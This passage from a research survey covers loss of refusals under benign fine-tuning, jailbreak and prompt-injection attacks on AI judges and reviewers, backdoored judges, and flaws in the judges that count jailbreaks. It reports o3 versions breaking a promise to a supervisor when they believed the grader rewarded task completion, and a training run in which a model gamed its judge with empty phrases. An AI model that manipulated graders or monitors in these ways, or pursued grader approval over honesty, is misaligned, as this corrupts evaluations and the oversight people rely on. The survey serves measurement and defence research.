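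Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that whether safety is forgotten may depend on the model. They removed the refusal direction from models trained only on the three tasks. In Llama, this eliminated 65% of the remaining refusals, close to the 69% it eliminated in the original model, so the old mechanism still seemed to work but led to a refusal less often. In Mistral, removing the direction no longer reduced refusals, though few were left to measure.

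A small amount of training on harmless data seems mostly to suppress refusals. Heavy training that also ruins a model's general knowledge probably erases some of what safety training taught, but even then a few dozen examples can restore refusals on standard tests.

### What protects ordinary users

Screening the training data for harmful content does little here. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples in Wang's main dataset and none of the 100 selected with He's method.

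Gentler training helps preserve safety. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, and Guo's results favour LoRA over full fine-tuning for small datasets. LoRA is not enough for larger datasets, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used it throughout, with 5,000 examples per task, and still saw refusals weaken in every sequence.

Adding safety examples to the data helps here too, as it did against harmful fine-tuning, but adding more of them doesn't always help more. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into Alpaca, 500 of them cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, while 1,000 cut it only to 22.1%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) warns that too many safety examples make a model reject harmless requests, and recommends choosing the most effective ones. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired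 with helpful answers, reduces this side effect. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of such requests from 30% to 50% in two of their Mistral sequences, the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on a difficult test fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but the rate at which it answered harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

Matching the original model's outputs had the smallest side effects, but it preserves that model's faults, so it suits a model like Llama 3 8B, which was fairly safe to begin with, better than Mistral 7B, which answered half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. The method also requires the model's scores for every possible next token, so a customer of a closed fine-tuning service would normally depend on the company to do it.

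Whichever method they use, users need to test the fine-tuned model on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, in every language they expect it to handle. Its performance on their own task is a poor guide to its safety. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Mistral's average score for writing code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every training method, while its attack success rate ranged from 1% to about 70%.

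## Jailbreak methods turned on AI judges

Testing a fine-tuned model can produce hundreds of replies, so testers usually have an AI judge score them. Developers also use AI judges to rank chatbots and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and some scientists use them to review papers. People and companies often benefit when their text gets a high score, and many methods developed for jailbreaks and prompt injections can raise that score.

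Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built RobustJudge, a framework for measuring how well judges resist such attacks. Its latest version covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models, including GPT-5.

### How the attacker's text reaches the judge

A judge's prompt typically contains the task, instructions for evaluating the answer, and a format for the verdict. Many prompts also list criteria or tell the model to act as an expert evaluator. In pointwise judging, the model M receives a prompt P₁ and one answer r, and returns a score, usually from 1 to 10:

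s = M(P₁, r).

In pairwise judging, it receives two answers and picks the better one:

p = M(P₂, r_a, r_b).

Many judges favour an answer because of its position, so testers usually run each comparison in both orders.

The platform writes the prompt, but the answer r comes from whoever wants a high score. The model reads both as one text, the weakness that Rao and colleagues' formula describes. RobustJudge assumes that attackers can put anything in their own answer but can't see rival answers or change the judge's prompt or weights. Digital signatures and encryption don't prevent this attack, because the malicious text is an authentic part of a legitimate submission.

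Training a model to rank instructions by source may not help much either, because models learn to take instructions from the user's message, and platforms often put the answers being judged in that message. The template that Li and colleagues recommend does this too.

### Simple attacks and their origins

Eight of the attacks are heuristic baselines, which need no feedback from the judge. Six of them add fixed text to a bad answer.

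| Attack | What the added text does |
|---|---|
| Naive | Asks for a high score |
| Escape characters | Sets the request apart from the answer with special characters |
| Context ignoring | Tells the judge to disregard its criteria |
| Fake completion | Claims that the grading is finished and supplies the result |
| Fake reasoning | Praises the answer in the style of a judge's assessment |
| Combined | Uses several of these together |

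The other two submit an empty answer or, in translation tasks, repeat the bad answer 128 times.

Most of the added texts come from work on prompt injection. Context ignoring is the direct instruction attack that Perez and Ribeiro tested on GPT-3 in 2022. Li and colleagues trace escape characters to Riley Goodside's attacks on GPT-3. They trace the naive request to a security guide by Rich Harang of Nvidia and fake completion to a blog post by Simon Willison. The combined attack comes from a 2024 benchmark of prompt injections. Fake reasoning, however, is a fixed-template version of an attack that Shi and colleagues had optimized specifically for AI judges.

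### Optimized attacks

The other seven attacks search for a text that fools the judge, and four of them were first developed as jailbreaks. PAIR originally used one model to repeatedly rewrite a prompt for another. Here it rewrites a bad answer, using the judge's score as feedback. TAP does the same but explores several lines of revision at once and drops the unpromising ones. The suffix search of Zou and colleagues uses gradients, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce new texts from successful ones. These last two need a model's weights, so against a closed judge they depend on texts developed on another model also working on the judge.

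The remaining three methods were designed to attack automatic evaluation. AdvEval looks for answers that the judge scores very differently from a separate evaluator. The "greedy" attack finds one phrase that raises the score of any answer it follows. The "cheating" attack imitates the layout of the judge's prompt and adds a string found by search.

A jailbreaker searches for text that makes an agreeable opening likely. Here the target is the verdict, so the attacker looks for the answer r that maximizes

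P(top score | P₁, r),

or, in a pairwise comparison, the probability that the judge picks r.

### How RobustJudge counts success

The benchmark has about 2,100 tasks in translation, summarization, programming, logic, mathematics and professional knowledge. For each task, a small model wrote a deliberately bad answer, and people checked that it was bad.

An attack might raise a score by improving the answer, so RobustJudge subtracts any change in quality. For a pointwise score s out of 10 and an automatic quality measure q between 0 and 1, the adjusted change is

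d = (s_after − s_before) / 10 − (q_after − q_before).

The attack counts as a success if d is above zero. If the score rises from 3 to 5 and the quality stays at 0.40, d is 0.20 and the attack has clearly worked. But if the score stays at 3 and the added text lowers the measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35, d is 0.05, which also counts as a success. The pointwise success rate therefore exaggerates the danger, and the average of d is more informative.

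The pairwise measure is easier to interpret. Each pair of answers is shown to the judge in both orders, and the measure is the share of comparisons in which the judge fails to prefer a good reference answer to the attacker's bad one. A judge choosing at random would fail 50% of the time. However, the measure also counts mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

### Simple attacks against optimized ones

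In the translation tests, the combined attack was the strongest against all four judges by every measure. Its success rate was 94.55% in pointwise judging and 51.06% in pairwise judging, so the judges did no better than chance at choosing a good translation over a bad one that contained the attack. The best optimized attacks rewrote the whole answer using the judge's feedback, but they were less effective than the combined attack in pairwise judging. The methods that searched for strings transferred poorly, and their average d was negative on all four judges.

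The simple attacks therefore did at least as well as the optimized ones. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from an earlier version of the study, calling the simple methods "disproportionately effective relative to their simplicity". But each search had a fixed budget, so the comparison doesn't show what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

The pairwise rates also depend heavily on the judge's prompt. When Li and colleagues compared three common templates on translation, the combined attack succeeded on average only 20% to 27% of the time against four small open judges. Fake completion succeeded against Mistral 7B 37.5% of the time with one template and 96.25% with another.

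Judges were easiest to manipulate on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the pairwise rate was 74.0% for summaries of code and 69.6% for summaries of text, but only about 30% for logic, mathematics and professional knowledge. In mathematics, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5 7B to 60.0% for Mistral 7B.

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5's average pointwise success rate over seven attacks was 82.8%, higher than GPT-4o's 71.3%, but its average d was only 0.12, or about one point on a ten-point scale. The open model gpt-oss-120b did worse on both measures, at 92.1% and 0.26. When the added text told it to disregard its criteria, its average d was 0.86, almost the full scale.

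The simple attacks failed against PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba. Li and colleagues then used a PAIR-style search to rewrite a flawed answer and added long stretches of irrelevant text. When they varied only the length of this added text, the overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10. They tested only one answer this way, and adding more text did not always raise the score.

### Defences for judges

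The table shows how eight defences performed on translation. For detectors, the last column gives the share of honest answers they let through; for the other methods, it shows how well they preserved the judge's normal scores.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Reduction (points) | Normal judging preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 16.8 | 42.9 | 29.7 |
| Flagging improbable text, passage by passage | 21.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
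| Asking a language model to spot attacks | 27.3 | 32.4 | 66.7 |
| Flagging improbable text, whole answer | 27.7 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Structured formatting of trusted and untrusted text | 59.8 | 6.5 | 84.1 |
| Delimiters around the answer | 61.1 | −1.4 | 93.4 |
| A warning about manipulation | 61.8 | −2.1 | 93.0 |
| Repeating the task after the answer | 63.8 | −4.1 | 92.2 |

The defences that changed only the layout or wording of the prompt helped little, and three made things slightly worse. The best compromise was to ask a language model whether the answer contained an attack, but this rejected a third of honest answers.

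A more thorough rewrite of the prompt worked better. Li and colleagues started from a common template and changed one component at a time, keeping the variants that best resisted fake completion. The final version tells the judge to write its own answer before judging the others and to explain its preference. It cut the success rate of fake completion on Mistral 7B from 96.25% to 14.17%, and it also helped against attacks they had not used to choose it. The combined attack still worked on Mistral 38.3% of the time. They did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, the kind Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 published defences for chatbots and agents.

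### Constant answers that win benchmarks

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program that gives the same useless answer to every question could top a leaderboard. The judge was a GPT-4 model from November 2023. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions, it compared each answer with a reference model's.

The fake answers that praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, and one that ordered the judge to pick it won none. An answer that imitated the judge's form succeeded. It appeared to end the real comparison and start another, with a trivial instruction and two empty answers. If the judge evaluated this second comparison instead of the real one, the empty answers gave it no basis for a choice, so its bias toward the first position decided the result. The forged form listed the attacker's entry first, and Zheng and colleagues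 designed the text to work even when the benchmark swapped the order of the real answers.

They then added a string found by random search. They ran the search on public instructions from another dataset, so the method did not need access to the benchmark's questions.

| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Handwritten fake | Fake with searched string |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
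| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval's length adjustment, meant to stop models from winning with long answers, helped the fake answer because it was short. Without the adjustment, the handwritten version won 59.5% of the time.

Optimization mattered far more with other judges. The handwritten fake won only 2.9% of comparisons with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. A longer search raised these rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. Whether a simple attack comes close to an optimized one depends on the judge and on how well the attacker has fitted the simple attack to the judge's prompt.

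Keeping the judge's exact prompt secret offers little protection. Zheng and colleagues searched for a winning answer using paraphrased versions of the template, and the result still won 92.1% of the time when Llama 3 8B judged with the original template. A filter for improbable text also failed to catch the handwritten fake.

### Strings with no answer in them

A judge might seem safer if it has the correct answer in front of it. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a judge often receives a question q, a reference answer a and the model's response o, and decides only whether they match:

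J(q, a, o) → yes or no.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in this setup when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept marking them correct.

The researchers then submitted ten such strings as answers to questions from five benchmarks. Some were opening phrases, and others were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The table shows how often judges accepted them.

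| Judge | Average (%) | Worst string and benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The researchers retrained the judge on 160,000 ordinary grading examples and 20,000 added solutions, each cut to its first sentence and labelled as incorrect. None of the ten test strings appeared among these additions, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of those strings. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

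Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce errors. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five tries lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics, where it cut the 72B model's error on a set of school problems from 87.6% to zero, possibly because a judge given the question starts solving it and then compares its own solution with the reference. Removing the question helped much less on general reasoning tasks, where the judge often needs to see it.

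### Hidden instructions to reviewers

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in arXiv preprints, using white text or tiny fonts that people overlook but models read. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

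The true number is probably higher, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break rules against using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the author and could, for example, ask for a review of a different paper. He proposes that journals hide harmless instructions, such as one to use look-alike letters, to detect reviewers who paste manuscripts into a chatbot.

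The papers show only that people tried the attack. When Lin asked a model explicitly for critical comments, the hidden instructions had no effect. In later experiments, the effect varied widely between models. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) adapted 15 attacks to paper reviewing and tested them on 13 models with 200 papers. The best attack changed the decision in up to 86.26% of cases on open models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that injected instructions substantially raised several models' scores for weak papers but had little effect on GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3 Flash, success depended most on the instruction's wording, but also on its position in the paper.

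A journal can look for hidden text by comparing the words stored in a file with those that a program recognizes in an image of the page. This check does not catch persuasive text that is visible to human readers.

### Whether this is the same problem as jailbreaking

Jailbreaks and judge manipulation are arguably one problem, because a judge is usually a model trained to follow instructions. If it follows an instruction in the attacker's text, it gives a wrong score for much the same reason that a jailbroken chatbot breaks its rules. Attackers can reuse jailbreak methods such as PAIR against judges by changing little more than the goal. A model that could reliably distinguish instructions from data would resist many attacks of both kinds.

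However, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out, these attacks aim to change an evaluation rather than produce harmful content. A request for a score of ten out of ten looks harmless, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still obey it. Defences that make refusals deeper or strengthen the refusal direction would probably not help, because the correct response is a fair score, not a refusal.

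A judge also has to read what the attacker wrote. If it rejects a suspicious answer, it may fail an honest student or author, whereas a chatbot can decline a suspicious request with little harm. Attackers differ in how much they can practise. Someone entering a public benchmark can test attacks against the published template, while the author of a paper may get one attempt and never see the reviewer's prompt.

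A successful attack on a judge is also harder to recognize than a successful jailbreak. A reader can often tell that a reply contains harmful instructions, but a score of 8 looks the same whether or not the judge was manipulated. Testers need to know what the score would have been without the manipulation, which is why RobustJudge needs a baseline and a separate measure of quality.

Several successful attacks on AI judges contain no instructions, which is the biggest difficulty for the argument that judge manipulation and jailbreaking have the same cause. Some use a punctuation mark or irrelevant filler, and others use fake reasoning to assert that the answer is good. These attacks exploit bad grading, which would remain even if models never followed instructions in the text they grade. Judge manipulation therefore overlaps with prompt injection, and only part of it has the same cause as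 jailbreaks that work through direct instructions. When the judge is a safety filter, manipulating it can also serve as a jailbreak, because a wrong verdict lets harmful content through.

### Other languages and tampered training data

An answer in a language that a judge reads too poorly to grade would be the closest equivalent of a translated harmful request. RobustJudge includes translation between English and Yoruba, but its template comparison averages the Yoruba results with those for Chinese and German, so the comparison doesn't show whether judges are easier to manipulate in Yoruba. A judge that reads a language badly would also make mistakes without an attacker.

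Translation does not always help the attacker. Among other strings, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested an English heading for a worked solution, which GPT-4o accepted between 10% and 41% of the time, depending on the benchmark. It accepted the Japanese equivalent at most 2.4% of the time. Japanese is not a low-resource language, so this is weak evidence about such languages, but it shows that a judge's weakness can depend on a particular wording.

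Fine-tuning attacks have a closer equivalent against judges. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a judge by adding a rare string to some of the answers in its training data, so that it would associate the string with a high score. They also trained the attacker's own model to put the string in every reply. The backdoor resembles the one Qi and colleagues put in a chatbot, which complied only when a request contained a trigger phrase.

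The table shows how tampering with 10% of the training data affected a judge based on Mistral 7B, which scored answers from 1 to 5.

| What the attacker controls | Average score, before → after | Replies given a 5 after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the texts, as when a developer collects web pages | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.25% |
| The texts and their scores, as a dishonest annotator would | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25.0% |
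| Also which examples to alter | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% |

An attacker with full control changed only examples that had not already scored 5, so the string was the only feature that explained the new score. Tampering with 1% of the data then raised the average score from about 1.4 to 4.6. For an attacker with the least control, subtler triggers based on style or sentence structure did not raise the score.

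The same method worked on a small safety judge, a version of Llama Guard. Tampering with the judge raised the attack's success rate at getting unsafe prompts past it from 45.0% to 82.9%. The judge's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 92.7%, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor.

One remedy is to train a compromised judge further on clean data, relying on catastrophic forgetting. When Tong and colleagues did this with their most heavily compromised judge, the share of the attacker's replies that scored 5 fell from 93.8% to 6.25%, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o mini also fell, from 45% to 35%. Averaging the weights of two judges, one trained to score answers and one to compare them, worked better. It cut the share to zero and raised agreement to 53.8%, even though both judges had been trained on tampered data.

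### Learning to please the grader

In the collapsed training run that Zhao, Liu and colleagues described, the model learned to exploit the judge without a human attacker, because reinforcement learning rewarded whatever the judge accepted. A more capable model might also learn to act on its beliefs about what the grader will reward.

This is hard to detect, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developer's goal as long as the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.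 Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the gap comes from the drop to 9% after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

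The documents alone can't explain the trend. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, but their response to documents about conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b also became more sensitive to the grader after training that taught it to cheat on tests, and its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

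These versions of o3 were not the released product, and safety training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may be less effective on a model that seeks approval, because the model may learn only what the grader rewards in each new setting.

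## Errors in the judges that count jailbreaks

Safety judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Flagging a harmless reply raises the attack success rate, and missing a harmful one lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 replies that three people had labelled. The replies came from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark. The judges were the classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this job and three small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to answer yes or no.

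Suppose an attack produces 100 replies, of which 40 are harmful. If each judge's precision and recall stay the same, it will flag

flagged = harmful × recall / precision.

The classifier catches about 39 of the 40 harmful replies (40 × 0.974). Since only 83.5% of its flags are correct, it must flag about 47 replies in total.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged if 40 of 100 are harmful |
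|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 |

The same replies could therefore give an attack success rate of 47% with the classifier as judge or 3% with Qwen2.5 3B. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which lowers the classifier's rate to 39%. But this corrects only for false alarms. Qwen2.5 3B mainly errs by missing harmful replies, so the correction moves its rate further from the truth, to about 2%.

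Precision also depends on how many replies are harmful. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the 596 replies were harmful and that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If a good defence left only 5 harmful replies in 100, the classifier would flag those 5 and about 15 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 20%. Multiplying that by the precision of 0.835 would give 17%, still well above the true rate of 5%.

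A better correction comes from medical screening, where tests make the same two kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate),

where the false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags. For the defended model, this gives (0.20 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or about 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For Qwen2.5 3B it is only about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would change the corrected rate by about 19 points.

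### When the replies change

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on new replies as on the labelled ones. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, identify three reasons why it may not:

- The model under attack may write in a different style from the models used to test the judge.
- The attack may distort the reply.
- Some kinds of harm are harder to recognize than others, as subtle propaganda is compared with explicit violence.

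The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They and hired annotators then rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the hired annotators' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

The paper's main comparison uses 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four published judges did only slightly better on average, with an accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

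Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not fix this. One judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not reliably help either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

The same HarmBench classifier judged 90% of Gao's replies correctly. Much of the gap probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues selected their replies. People labelled only those that another judge had flagged as harmful, since most of the rest were obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these 6,642 replies were harmful, or 22%, though it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. Gao's replies, by contrast, came from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate the classifier.

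The "coin flip" therefore describes the judges' accuracy on doubtful replies, and they would do much better across all of a model's replies. But doubtful replies matter a great deal when a single flag counts an attack as successful. The design also doesn't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) reports a less extreme result. Its 300 test replies included 100 harmless ones chosen because they resembled harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of all the harmless replies in the set. Three experts agreed about 95% of the time, so most of these cases were not hard for people to judge.

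### How an attack can exploit the judge

An attack that tries each request many times gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. The attack can therefore appear to succeed on nearly every request even if the model never gives harmful help.

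Schwinn and colleagues found an example of this with Best-of-N, which repeatedly sends randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks shown, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This does not undermine the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues read every flagged reply themselves. The problem affects tests that rely on the judge alone, such as *SALSA* (November 2026), which still counted a request as broken if a classifier flagged any of 100 attempts.

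An attack can also exploit a judge's errors by using its verdicts to guide the search. One of the five attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, looks for suffixes that produce replies the judge classifies as harmful, so it may find replies that the judge misclassifies. Schwinn and colleagues saw no clear rise in human-rated harmfulness as the attacks' searches progressed. However, they had labelled only flagged replies, which were relatively harmful from the start, so this is weak evidence that the searches achieved nothing.

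They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. If each flag has a 30% chance of being right, five independent flags give an 83% chance that at least one reply is harmful. The actual chance is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request is likely to wrongly flag similar ones.

### Style and benign framing

Judges can also miss harm because of how a reply is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting almost never changed whether a reply was harmful. In a separate test, they added harmless text before and after the original replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies each judge missed.

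| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 100 |

WildGuard had been the most accurate judge on the original replies, so accuracy on those replies was a poor guide to robustness. The HarmBench classifier held up against the added text in this test, but it missed up to 94% of harmful replies when Eiras and colleagues appended a much longer harmless passage. Rewriting replies as bullet points had little effect on any judge.

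Gao also added benign framing to harmful replies without changing the harmful text. At least one of four framings reversed between 57% and 100% of the AI judges' correct "harmful" verdicts, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. Two annotators examined 80 of the reversed cases and, after resolving five disagreements, found that all 80 replies were still harmful. But with access to the classifier's weights, Gao used a suffix search to reverse 21 of 30 of its verdicts.

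Gao's AI judges were small models with a single untuned prompt, so the results may not apply to better judges. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested eight judges, most of them newer or larger, on 600 replies. They also had most of the judges score the same reply repeatedly, to see how often a verdict changed by chance. Framing barely changed most judges' verdicts, but a few judges were vulnerable to particular framings. A token refusal placed before the harmful text reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Presenting the text as course material reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts. No framing reversed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than its verdicts varied by chance.

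The judge's instructions also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, the 19.9% figure fell to 1.7%. The prompt may therefore partly explain the low recall of Gao's AI judges, as Gao acknowledges.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A judge can correctly recognize that a model did not refuse and still be wrong to count a harmful answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score that separates the two:

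score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

In the formula, "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An AI judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, and the formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and scores 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness gets their average, 0.375. A rambling reply with no usable information gets 0, the same as a refusal.

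The researchers compared this score and several older methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average. The GPT-4 judge from Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning study scored replies 0.21 too high, and PAIR's judge scored them 0.15 too high. The new score and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01.

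Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for requests in Scottish Gaelic, but GPT-4's replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Yong and colleagues had labelled their replies by hand, so human labelling doesn't make a success rate reliable unless researchers agree on what counts as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues saw a related problem in their own translation test, where 31 of the 50 final replies they reviewed from Vicuna 7B merely translated the request back into English.

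A convincing reply can still be wrong, and few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by making models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy lost:

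tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

The jailbreak tax is the relative loss of accuracy on questions that the jailbroken model answers. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 93.9%. PAIR's tax was as high as 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. Fine-tuning and prompts with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, so getting past a refusal does not inevitably cause such a loss. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax.

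PAIR was among the most effective attacks by Souly's score. That score favors specific and convincing answers, so a wrong answer can still score well. PAIR also rewrites the request, so the model may be answering a different question from the original.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that stronger Claude models did lose less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions and used the best of ten prompting strategies for each combination. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks were ciphers, which stronger models decode better, and none used another model to rewrite the request, as PAIR does. The different mix of attacks may explain much of the disagreement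 between the two studies.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% and got 92% to 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's biology classifier, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a leading model less capable. However, the questions were all multiple-choice. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

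### Measuring better, and which figures to doubt

Researchers first need to define a successful jailbreak, and to compare only success rates that use the same definition. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates based on different definitions to comparing one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. More precise measurement would not make such a comparison meaningful.

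Researchers then need human labels for a sample of replies from the same models, attacks and kinds of harm. The sample should include replies that the judge did not flag, because recall can't be estimated without them. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge catches 90% of positive cases and has a false alarm rate of 30%. If it has scored a very large number of replies and flagged 30% of them, about 200 labels are enough to estimate the true rate to within a range of 10 percentage points. A paper that compares several attacks may need more than one set of labels, because error rates vary between attacks.

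Nguyen and colleagues add that the final judge should, where possible, differ from the one that guided the attack, and that researchers should send the unaltered requests as many times as the attack does. Gao recommends testing the judge with benign framing. Researchers can measure how much of a model's ability a jailbreak preserves by asking harmless questions with known answers, as Nikolić and colleagues did.

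High success rates deserve the most caution when they come from checking replies for refusal phrases, especially for translations, ciphers and other attacks that tend to produce garbled replies. Zou and colleagues' suffix results from 2023 relied on this check. Rates that count the best of many attempts are also doubtful unless people have read the replies flagged as successful.

Rankings of models and attacks can also change with the judge or the test settings. Zhou's eight judges, one of which only matched phrases, were unanimous on just 55.5% of the unaltered replies, and they disagreed about which of four models was safest. Nguyen and colleagues kept the same judge but reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many replies and searches each attack was allowed.

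Low rates can be just as misleading. If a new defence appears to cut attack success to 3%, the model may have become safer, or the judge may be missing most of the harmful replies. Qwen2.5 3B, used as a judge, would label only 3% of replies harmful when 40% were.
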